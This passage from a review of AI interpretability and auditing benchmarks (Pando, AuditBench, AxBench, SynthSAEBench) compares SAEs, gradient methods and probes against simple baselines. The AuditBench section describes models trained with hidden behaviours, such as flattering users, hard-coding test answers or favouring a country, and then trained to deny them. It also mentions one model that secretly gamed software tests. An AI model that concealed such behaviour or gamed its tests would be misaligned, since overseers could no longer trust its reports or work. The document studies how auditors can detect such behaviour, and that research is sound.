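| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.0% | – |

The truthful models show the elicitation confounder. A researcher who compared relevance patching only with the ten pairs would report a gain of 6.4 points and miss that asking the model gains 8.8. When the explanations are false, asking the model does slightly worse than ignoring the explanations.

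On models with false explanations or none, the two gradient methods improve on the ten pairs by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing range from 1.7 points below the ten pairs to 0.5 above, so they provide no reliable benefit.

Tree voting makes the gradient methods look less impressive. Without using the model's internals, it comes within a point of gradient saliency in every setting and nearly ties with relevance patching when explanations are false. An auditor could therefore get much of the same gain by making better use of the ten answers. Tree voting does benefit from the prior knowledge that the rule is a tree of depth 4 or less. It is also clearly worse than the gradient methods at naming the right fields, which suggests that gradients contain information the ten answers lack. Weighting the voting trees by the gradient scores might combine the two advantages.

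The accuracy gain depends on tree depth. Among models without explanations, relevance patching is 6.5 points more accurate than the ten pairs at depth 2 (90.4% against 83.9%), but at depth 4 it reaches only 60.8%, compared with 59.0% for copying the nearest neighbour. It is still much better at identifying the right fields at depth 4, with an F1 of 56.7% against 34.0%. A depth-4 tree has 15 tests, and ten answers are too few to locate all the thresholds.

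*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), a study of models trained to have a chosen behaviour, shows that some trees are simpler than their depth suggests. A depth-2 tree with two yes-or-no fields has four endings. If two endings are yes and two are no, there are six possible arrangements. Four of these depend on only one field, and the other two depend on whether the fields match. A single field exactly reproduced the rule followed by ten of the 20 car models with depth-2 trees and two of the 20 with depth-3 trees.

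Even where one field isn't enough, the best single-field rule averaged 80% accuracy on the car models at depth 3 and 71% at depth 4, compared with the 71% and 61% that relevance patching reached across the three scenarios. The comparison isn't fair, because choosing the best rule requires all 100 answers, so its accuracy is an upper limit for single-field rules. But it shows that the methods often missed a more accurate rule that was also simpler than the planted one.

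Scores for individual models are noisy. Wang and colleagues ran relevance patching five times on one depth-3 model, and the method's accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% because GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule nearly every time. Averaging over 240 models reduces this noise, but the 90% confidence intervals for most methods still extend about two percentage points either way.

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, a programming agent, look for a better method. In about 25 hours it tried 78 variants, including SAE units, attention weights and probes, and settled on the combined procedure from the fuel-economy example. That procedure beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on the car models Claude Code had worked with and by 1.4 points on the other scenarios. Most of these gains are within the margin of error.

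### What a tool shows about the input

Every car description mentions the car's condition, so an SAE unit for that concept is active whether or not the condition affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this explains the poor results. For 80 car models, they used each tool to score the importance of each two-valued field. They measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether it belonged to the planted rule.

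With relevance patching, a field's membership in the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores, and its identity explained 3%. For gradient saliency, the figures were 19% and 5%. For the logit lens, membership explained 2% and identity 47%, so some fields scored higher than others whatever the rule was. One way of ranking SAE units gave 0.2% for membership and 33% for identity. The SAE method in the results table had no strong bias towards particular fields, but its scores didn't reflect the rule either.

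A related test compared a field's scores when it was in the rule with its scores when it wasn't. Relevance patching scored the field higher when it was in the rule 90% of the time, and gradient saliency did so 85% of the time. The logit lens and the SAE methods did so about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

This is stronger evidence about the descriptions of SAE units than about the units. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by finding the units whose descriptions mention it. For the SAE method in the results table, the descriptions mentioned a given field only 0.2 to 0.3 times on average, so the scores could hardly reflect the rule. Units with unrelated or missing descriptions may still carry the relevant information in a form that GPT-5.1 couldn't use.

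### How much information a gain requires

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten pairs, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the given information, then

$$\text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

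The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. It is given here in nats. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question provides about 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely.

In the proof, an ideal predictor without the tool assigns probability $p$ to a yes, guesses the likelier answer, and is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The tool's output changes $p$ to $p'$, so the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average of $|p' - p|$. By Pinsker's inequality, $|p' - p|$ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two predictions. The average of that divergence is the mutual information, which gives the bound.

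A five-point gain in accuracy therefore requires at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats. Suppose an ideal predictor assigns equal probability to yes and no, and the tool moves the probability of yes to 0.55 half the time and to 0.45 otherwise. Accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, and the tool provides 0.00501 nats, almost exactly the minimum. But if the probability starts at 0.9 and moves to 0.95 or 0.85, the predictor guesses yes either way. The tool provides more information, about 0.014 nats, without improving accuracy.

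The bound applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A tool could improve GPT-5.1's score without adding information, by highlighting a pattern in the ten pairs that GPT-5.1 had missed. Tree voting used the same ten pairs and beat GPT-5.1 by 2.1 points on the models without explanations, so GPT-5.1 had room to improve without new information. A gain of five points therefore doesn't prove that a tool supplied 0.005 nats. That amount is also less than 1% of the information in a balanced yes-or-no answer, so the bound rules out very little unless a tool is almost completely uninformative.

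### How far the Pando results reach

Zhong and colleagues used SAEs and transcoders trained on the original Gemma model and didn't retrain them on the fine-tuned models, so they might miss any new directions that fine-tuning created for the planted rule. As a partial check, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original. The SAE method still didn't reliably beat the method using the ten pairs, scoring 0.5 points lower with one kind of text and 1.7 higher with another. Retraining the SAEs would test this more directly, but it could give the SAEs many more examples of the model's decisions than the other methods receive.

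The task also suits gradient methods because each field has its own words in the input, so adding up the gradients for those words gives one importance score per field. This would not work if a model based its decisions on something that no particular word expresses, such as how experienced the user seems. Pando therefore tests whether a tool can identify which visible inputs matter, not whether it can find a hidden variable that the model has inferred. Each fine-tuned model has only about two billion parameters and follows a short rule, so a tool's performance on Pando may be a poor guide to its performance on larger models with more complicated behaviour.

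The limit of ten questions also favours the tools. Anyone who can compute gradients has the model's weights, so they can run it as often as they like, changing one field at a time to see whether the answer changes. Zhong and colleagues do this to establish which fields matter, giving each field 10,000 random values while holding the others fixed, but they don't allow the competing methods to do it. Fixing the questions is a sensible way to compare the information in different tools, but it doesn't show that an auditor with the weights would need gradients. Relevance patching beat the pairs alone by about 10 points with three pairs, and by less as the number of pairs grew.

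### AuditBench and unequal budgets

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) put fewer restrictions on the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from thousands of invented documents describing it. The team then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Some learned this by imitating replies that didn't reveal it, and others through Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises confessions.

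Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model using ordinary chat and usually one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if a judge model rated any guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best results, 52% to 58%, came from black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. The same techniques without the helper did no better than chat. SAEs and the logit lens helped little, and activation steering meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

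How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the models had been trained. On models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive replies, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models trained with KTO, they averaged almost four points less than chat. In one group, SAEs raised the number of audits that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the black-box tools with a helper detected it in 15.

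Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence. One model secretly hard-coded the answers to software tests, and the SAE method listed a unit for the input and output formats of programming problems. But the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. In Pando, GPT-5.1 ignored horsepower although relevance patching had ranked it second.

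Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't control what the models reveal about themselves or limit the number of black-box questions, so it can't isolate what a white-box tool contributes. The budgets were unequal, since the SAE, the logit lens and one other white-box tool ran on 50 fixed, general prompts, while the helper could write new prompts to follow up a suspicion. A bias that appears only in discussions of specific laws may not show up in the activations from those 50 prompts.

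This is a fair objection to treating AuditBench as a measure of how much information each tool provides. An auditor choosing a tool may care more about AuditBench's result, since auditors can usually ask as many questions as they want. AuditBench lacks a useful baseline for either purpose: an agent that makes ten guesses without interacting with the model. Flattery and excessive deference are well-known faults of language models, so such an agent would probably succeed some of the time.

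### How the training recipe changes the test

Zhong and colleagues planted their rules by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Wang and colleagues used DPO to retrain 80 of Pando's car models, all from the group without explanations. The new models had the same rules and met the same 95% standard.

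The original recipe had damaged the models' other abilities. They scored 86% as high as the original Gemma on a test of general conversation, and a judge model could tell their written solutions to maths problems from Gemma's about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After DPO, they scored about 94% as high as Gemma on the conversation test, and the judge was right 53% to 58% of the time.

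The damage affects the baseline of asking a model for its reasons. When Wang and colleagues asked one of the original models for a reason, it produced nothing, probably because it had learned to stop after a single "yes" or "no". The model had partly lost the ability to give reasons, which an auditor might mistake for hiding them.

Retraining may also affect the logit lens. The accuracy of rules based on the logit lens tended to improve more when retraining restored more of a model's general abilities. Together, the changes in four measures of damage explained 25% of the variation in how much that accuracy changed, beyond what tree depth explained. This correlation doesn't establish that retraining helps the logit lens on average or changes its rank among the tools.

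One example shows how retraining could help. A depth-3 model rejected most BMWs and accepted most Toyotas. Across all layers and the six BMWs the model rejected, "BMW" appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens 13 times in the original version and 64 times in the retrained version. The accuracy of the resulting rules rose from 56% to 76%. The paper also gives 56% as the accuracy of the best single-field rule for this model, which can't be right if brand alone predicts about 84% of the model's answers, as the paper reports elsewhere.

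Among the original models, those with better general abilities were easier for almost every tool to explain, because simple rules are easier to recover and learning them does less damage to the model. Without a simple baseline, Wang and colleagues might have concluded that less damaged models are easier to interpret. The baseline bases its rules only on the ten pairs and receives nothing from the model except ten answers, yet the correlation was just as strong for it. Once they controlled for how well a single field could reproduce each rule, the correlations were no longer significant.

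They then trained medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, sex or age and had a language model audit 163 of them. Less damaged models weren't always easier to audit. One white-box tool's output showed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of the bias about sex in models with better conversation scores.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning and advise against mixing in general chat data, because it left detectable traces in the models' written reasoning. They also suggest moving the trained weights partway back towards the original model's. In one medical model, keeping 80% of the change preserved the planted bias and restored some of the lost abilities, but keeping 60% or less weakened the bias too much. In Pando, they retrained only models without explanations, so it is unknown whether asking truthful models trained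 with DPO would still match the best tools.

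## Whether synthetic results predict results on real language models

Apart from its planted rule, a Pando model is an ordinary language model. Most planted tasks are far more artificial, and their results matter only if they carry over to ordinary models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that at least the failures carry over. They call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because it is built to satisfy the SAEs' main assumption, that features are directions. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reason similarly about real models in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tested methods on very simple changes to a model's output and treated the results as an upper limit on how well the methods work.

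### When the artificial task is the harder one

The lower-bound argument requires the artificial task to be easier than the real one in every respect that affects the method, and intuition about this is unreliable. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, three of the four SAE designs did worse on the simpler task, recovering fewer of the planted features when the frequencies were equal than when they were long-tailed, which is more realistic.

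SynthSAEBench may also be harder than a large language model in some respects. Its planted directions have an average cosine of about 0.15 with their closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves calculate that even ten trillion random directions in a model with 6,000 dimensions would have closest-neighbour cosines below 0.1. The noise in a unit's reading also depends on how many other features are active. SynthSAEBench has about 34 active features in 768 dimensions, so a model with 6,000 dimensions would need roughly 266 active features of equal strength to be as noisy, and nobody knows how many are active in a real model.

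The generator also chooses feature directions at random, without regard to which features occur together. A trained network can arrange its features so that those that often occur together overlap little, which could make the synthetic features harder to separate than real ones. Alternatively, real models might give related concepts similar directions, which would make the real features harder to separate.

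The recommended SAEs deliberately have fewer units than there are planted features. If a million units are enough for an SAE trained on a real language model, the benchmark is harder than the real task in this respect too.

A design can also fail on synthetic data because of its settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took their JumpReLU training procedure from work on language models, but changed the starting threshold and other settings to suit the synthetic data. They also adjusted the extra loss term in Matryoshka SAEs. Without such changes, a design might do badly on the synthetic data but well on the language models researchers tuned it for.

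Even a genuine failure on synthetic data doesn't fully support Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that the bottleneck is SAE design and training rather than the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs have problems even when that assumption holds. But SAEs could have the same problems on a language model that also has non-linear features, and the synthetic data can't show how much each contributes to the failures there.

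Successes on synthetic tasks are less likely than failures to carry over to real language models. For a success to carry over, the synthetic task would have to be at least as hard as the real one in every respect, which is implausible when the data is generated from the method's own assumption. Changing only the frequencies of the planted features cut TopK's near-perfect recovery by more than half, and Chanin could not confirm that his improved SAEs also did better on language models.

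### AxBench

To learn whether synthetic results carry over to ordinary language models, researchers need to compare methods with simple baselines on those models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The tests used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from published descriptions of SAE units. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts expressing each concept, and the supervised methods were trained on 144 labeled examples per concept. The detection test included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

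For steering, each method changed the model's activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that worked best on five instructions and tested it on five others. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

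| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

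Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. For detection, "prompting" means asking a judge model to rate the text for the presence of the concept.

Difference in means beat SAEs at both detection and steering, and prompting steered far better than either. But much of the SAEs' poor detection comes from the descriptions of their units. Choosing each unit by the training labels instead of its description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues also attribute the SAEs' results partly to poor descriptions. The supervised methods don't have this problem, because they learn from texts written to fit the description.

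This affects the comparison with synthetic tests, which use the known ground truth to match each SAE unit to a feature, so a wrong description doesn't lower a unit's score on SynthSAEBench. The closest equivalent in AxBench is the SAE unit chosen using labels, which scored only 0.023 below the linear probe.

In AxBench, counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best methods, without any access to the model. AxBench's detection scores are therefore weak evidence about what the model represents. The steering scores do depend on the model, but they don't track the detection scores. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, and using labels to choose SAE units didn't improve steering. The comparison didn't include steering with a random direction, so it's unclear how much of the SAE's steering score of 0.165 any direction of similar strength would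 achieve.

### A reply in favour of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels make SAEs much better at steering. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE unit in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured how well its firing predicts each tag. They discarded tags with too few posts, discarded units that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best unit-tag pairs. They tuned this procedure on seven forums and one layer, and kept the other four forums and the other layer for testing.

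On several forums, steering with these units came close to the score that AxBench reports for LoRA. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap mostly closed when only expression of the concept was scored. Leaving out the filter for effects on the output made little difference, so units chosen because they detect a topic often steered towards it too. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing units with labels did not improve steering.

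The SAE and LoRA scores aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the SAE on their own tags but took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts came from SAE descriptions. Their tags are easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts, and they are the tags that the SAE's units matched best. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the same tags would show whether the SAE comes close to it.

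Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that AxBench put SAEs at a disadvantage by using one steering strength for all units, but Wu and colleagues report that they chose the strength separately for each concept. The reply shows that some SAE units control the topics they detect, which AxBench's averages hide, but not that an SAE has a good unit for whatever concept a researcher needs.

### Probes on SAE units

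*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE units whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, to Gemma-2-9B's original activations.

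To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, they simulated a researcher who picks the method with the best validation score for each task. They compared the researcher's test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher who could use SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the researcher who couldn't.

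Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data are poor, because a few meaningful units should leave less room for overfitting. They tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half the labels flipped at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on its French translation.

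One result from Kantamneni and colleagues depended heavily on the strength of the baselines. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each SAE unit's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. When the baselines could also combine information across tokens, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

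These results don't show that the SAEs failed to find the model's features, because even the true features might improve probes only slightly, as Kantamneni and colleagues note. This possibility doesn't arise in SynthSAEBench, where each label is a planted feature and a perfect SAE would always have a unit that matches it. In a real language model, the label "ran on the front page" may not correspond to any feature.

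### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise users who want help with something harmful. They tested the probes on new data sets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The test also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous text.

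An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. Single SAE units did much worse. Probes on about 20 units fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but lost accuracy on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap for single units.

Part of the loss comes from the SAE's reconstruction. When the team trained a linear probe on reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC was 0.002 lower on similar prompts but 0.048 lower on the new ones. Experimenters could run the same test on synthetic data by training the SAE and the probes, then changing which planted features occur together.

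The baseline scored 0.999, so this task couldn't have shown an advantage for the SAE. Smith and colleagues also list several possible explanations for the result, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's features and that the SAE may have missed some of those features. They say that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, but they reduced their work on SAEs because clear successes against good baselines were so rare.

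### Finding what nobody has labeled

The strongest practical case for SAEs is that researchers can use them to find things they weren't looking for, whereas a supervised probe needs a concept chosen in advance. Both teams found examples. Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE unit for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the probes. The linear probe therefore benefited from the SAE, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs.

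Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit for punctuation that separated human text from text written by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT examples more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then ran their ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

The probe was therefore enough to find the flaw, but the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the probe. A fairer test would be to plant a flaw in a data set, give the SAE to one group of researchers and the probe to another, and measure how often and how quickly each group finds the flaw.

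SAEs may also have the advantage of separating causes that an ordinary probe can mix into one direction. Kantamneni and colleagues also found an SAE unit that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences and did better than logistic regression on examples whose original labels were wrong. But on the whole test set, with corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate, so the unit must have made more errors than logistic regression on sentences whose original labels were correct.

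### Swapping variables and steering towards words

Mueller and colleagues used MIB to test whether methods can locate a variable that ordinary language models use. For example, in a multiple-choice question about the colour of a box, the variable might be the position of the right answer. The researcher copies the supposed feature from a prompt whose answer is D into one whose answer is B. If the feature carries the position, the model should now answer D.

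Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples of such swaps to learn which directions to exchange, did best. This is unsurprising, since its training resembles the test. SAE units did no better than plain neurons, which is more informative because SAEs are supposed to improve on neurons.

A researcher relying on SynthSAEBench would have expected SAEs to do much better than neurons. Its planted directions are unrelated to the individual neurons, so a neuron's cosine similarity with its closest planted feature is only about 0.15, while the best SAE averages 0.78. The synthetic and real-model results may still be compatible, because swapping many neurons together could change a variable that no single neuron represents.

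Bhalla and colleagues tested steering on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8b, with 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics such as coffee, snow and yoga. They made the logit lens reversible, so they could raise a word's score at a middle layer and convert the scores back into an activation. This generally worked better than SAEs, probes or other steering directions. But steering often made the text less coherent, and simple prompting did better.

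The logit lens did well in Bhalla and colleagues' test, although it did not help with Pando's planted rules. Their test measures steering towards words, which is easiest for the lens because its features are words in the model's vocabulary. Pando instead tests whether a method can explain why the model made a decision. A method that does worse than the lens in Bhalla and colleagues' test might still do better with a concept that no single word expresses.

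### Five patterns on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models because the benchmark reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in those models. They cite earlier work for each pattern, so none is a prediction that later experiments confirmed. Their results match the direction of each pattern, but they don't show that any difference is the same size as in language models.

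Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but do well on other scores, as *SAEBench* had reported. Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern, which Chanin had reported in 2025. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the 113-task study's team, had also warned that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

The Matryoshka result may depend on the planted hierarchy. It held across different correlation strengths, feature frequencies and hierarchy depths, but every version tested had a hierarchy. On Korznikov and colleagues' independent features, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear lead. Evidence from real models is also mixed. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on eight SAE designs, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

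Labeled probes also beat SAEs on both synthetic and real tasks. This is reasonable agreement in direction, but the real tasks include labels that may not be features, and the scores differ. More active units also raise recall and lower precision, but this is weak evidence because we would expect it of almost any detector. The last pattern is that BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this after adjusting JumpReLU's settings for the synthetic data, so it shows that the two designs can match each other there, but not that settings carry over between synthetic data and real models.

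A stronger test would start with a synthetic result that nobody has yet seen on a language model. For instance, the synthetic data suggest that Matching Pursuit reconstructs better because it fits the overlap between features. If so, its lead in reconstruction should shrink in models with more dimensions, other things being equal. Researchers could check this by training the SAEs on different-sized models from the same family.

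### Features that may not be directions

Another objection is that real features may look nothing like the planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features may be curved or need several dimensions, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to plant. They also don't know how many features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy would be realistic.

Suppose a model represents the hour of the day as a point on a circle in two dimensions. An SAE could place 12 units at equal intervals around the circle and activate the nearest one. This would explain about 98% of the variance, and each unit would have a sensible description, such as "early afternoon". But no single unit would represent the underlying variable, which is the angle. MCC can't score this SAE properly, because the circle has no list of true directions to match the units against.

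Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that failures on linear features are informative even if real features are more complicated. That is fair if the synthetic task is otherwise no harder, but it doesn't support using the benchmark to rank designs or to predict successes. They also present the benchmark as a complement to tests on language models, for trying out ideas quickly before checking them on a real model. This use needs only a rough relation between synthetic and real results, since the check on a real model catches designs that succeed only on synthetic data. Researchers can still discard a good design because it does worse on the synthetic task than it would on real models.

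The researchers hope to generate data with other kinds of features and compare how SAEs behave when trained on each kind with how they behave when trained on real models. A close match would be evidence that real models have that kind of feature only if the other kinds produced clearly different behaviour. The five patterns can't yet provide such evidence, because nobody has checked whether curved features would produce them too.

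Smith and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a language model has a set of "true concepts" for an SAE to find. If it doesn't, recovering a planted list tests a goal that can't be met on real models. Researchers could still test whether an SAE helps with a practical task, as in the comparisons above. But if the SAE fails, they can't tell whether it missed the model's true concepts or the model had none.

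### Agreement by type of method

Some methods appear to do well in one setting and badly in the other because the tasks differ. In AxBench, two gradient attribution methods had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.25 for detecting concepts, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On Pando, gradient methods were the best of the methods that use model internals at finding which inputs affect a decision, a task closer to what gradient methods measure.

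| Methods | Planted tasks | Ordinary language models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs against labeled probes | Probes usually detect planted features and board positions better | Probes usually win | In direction |
| SAEs against neurons | SAEs should match planted directions far better | No difference in MIB | No |
| Linear probes against simple baselines | Recent tokens did better on one hidden-state task | Word counts nearly tied in AxBench | Yes, on these tasks |
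| Circuit discovery | Most edge methods beat a random ranking | Attribution and trained masks do best in MIB | Partial, since nobody knows the true circuits |
| Gradient attribution | Good on Pando's rules, mixed on planted shapes | Below chance at detecting concepts in AxBench | Unclear, because the jobs differ |
| Logit lens | No reliable help on Pando | Good at steering towards single words | Unclear, because the jobs differ |
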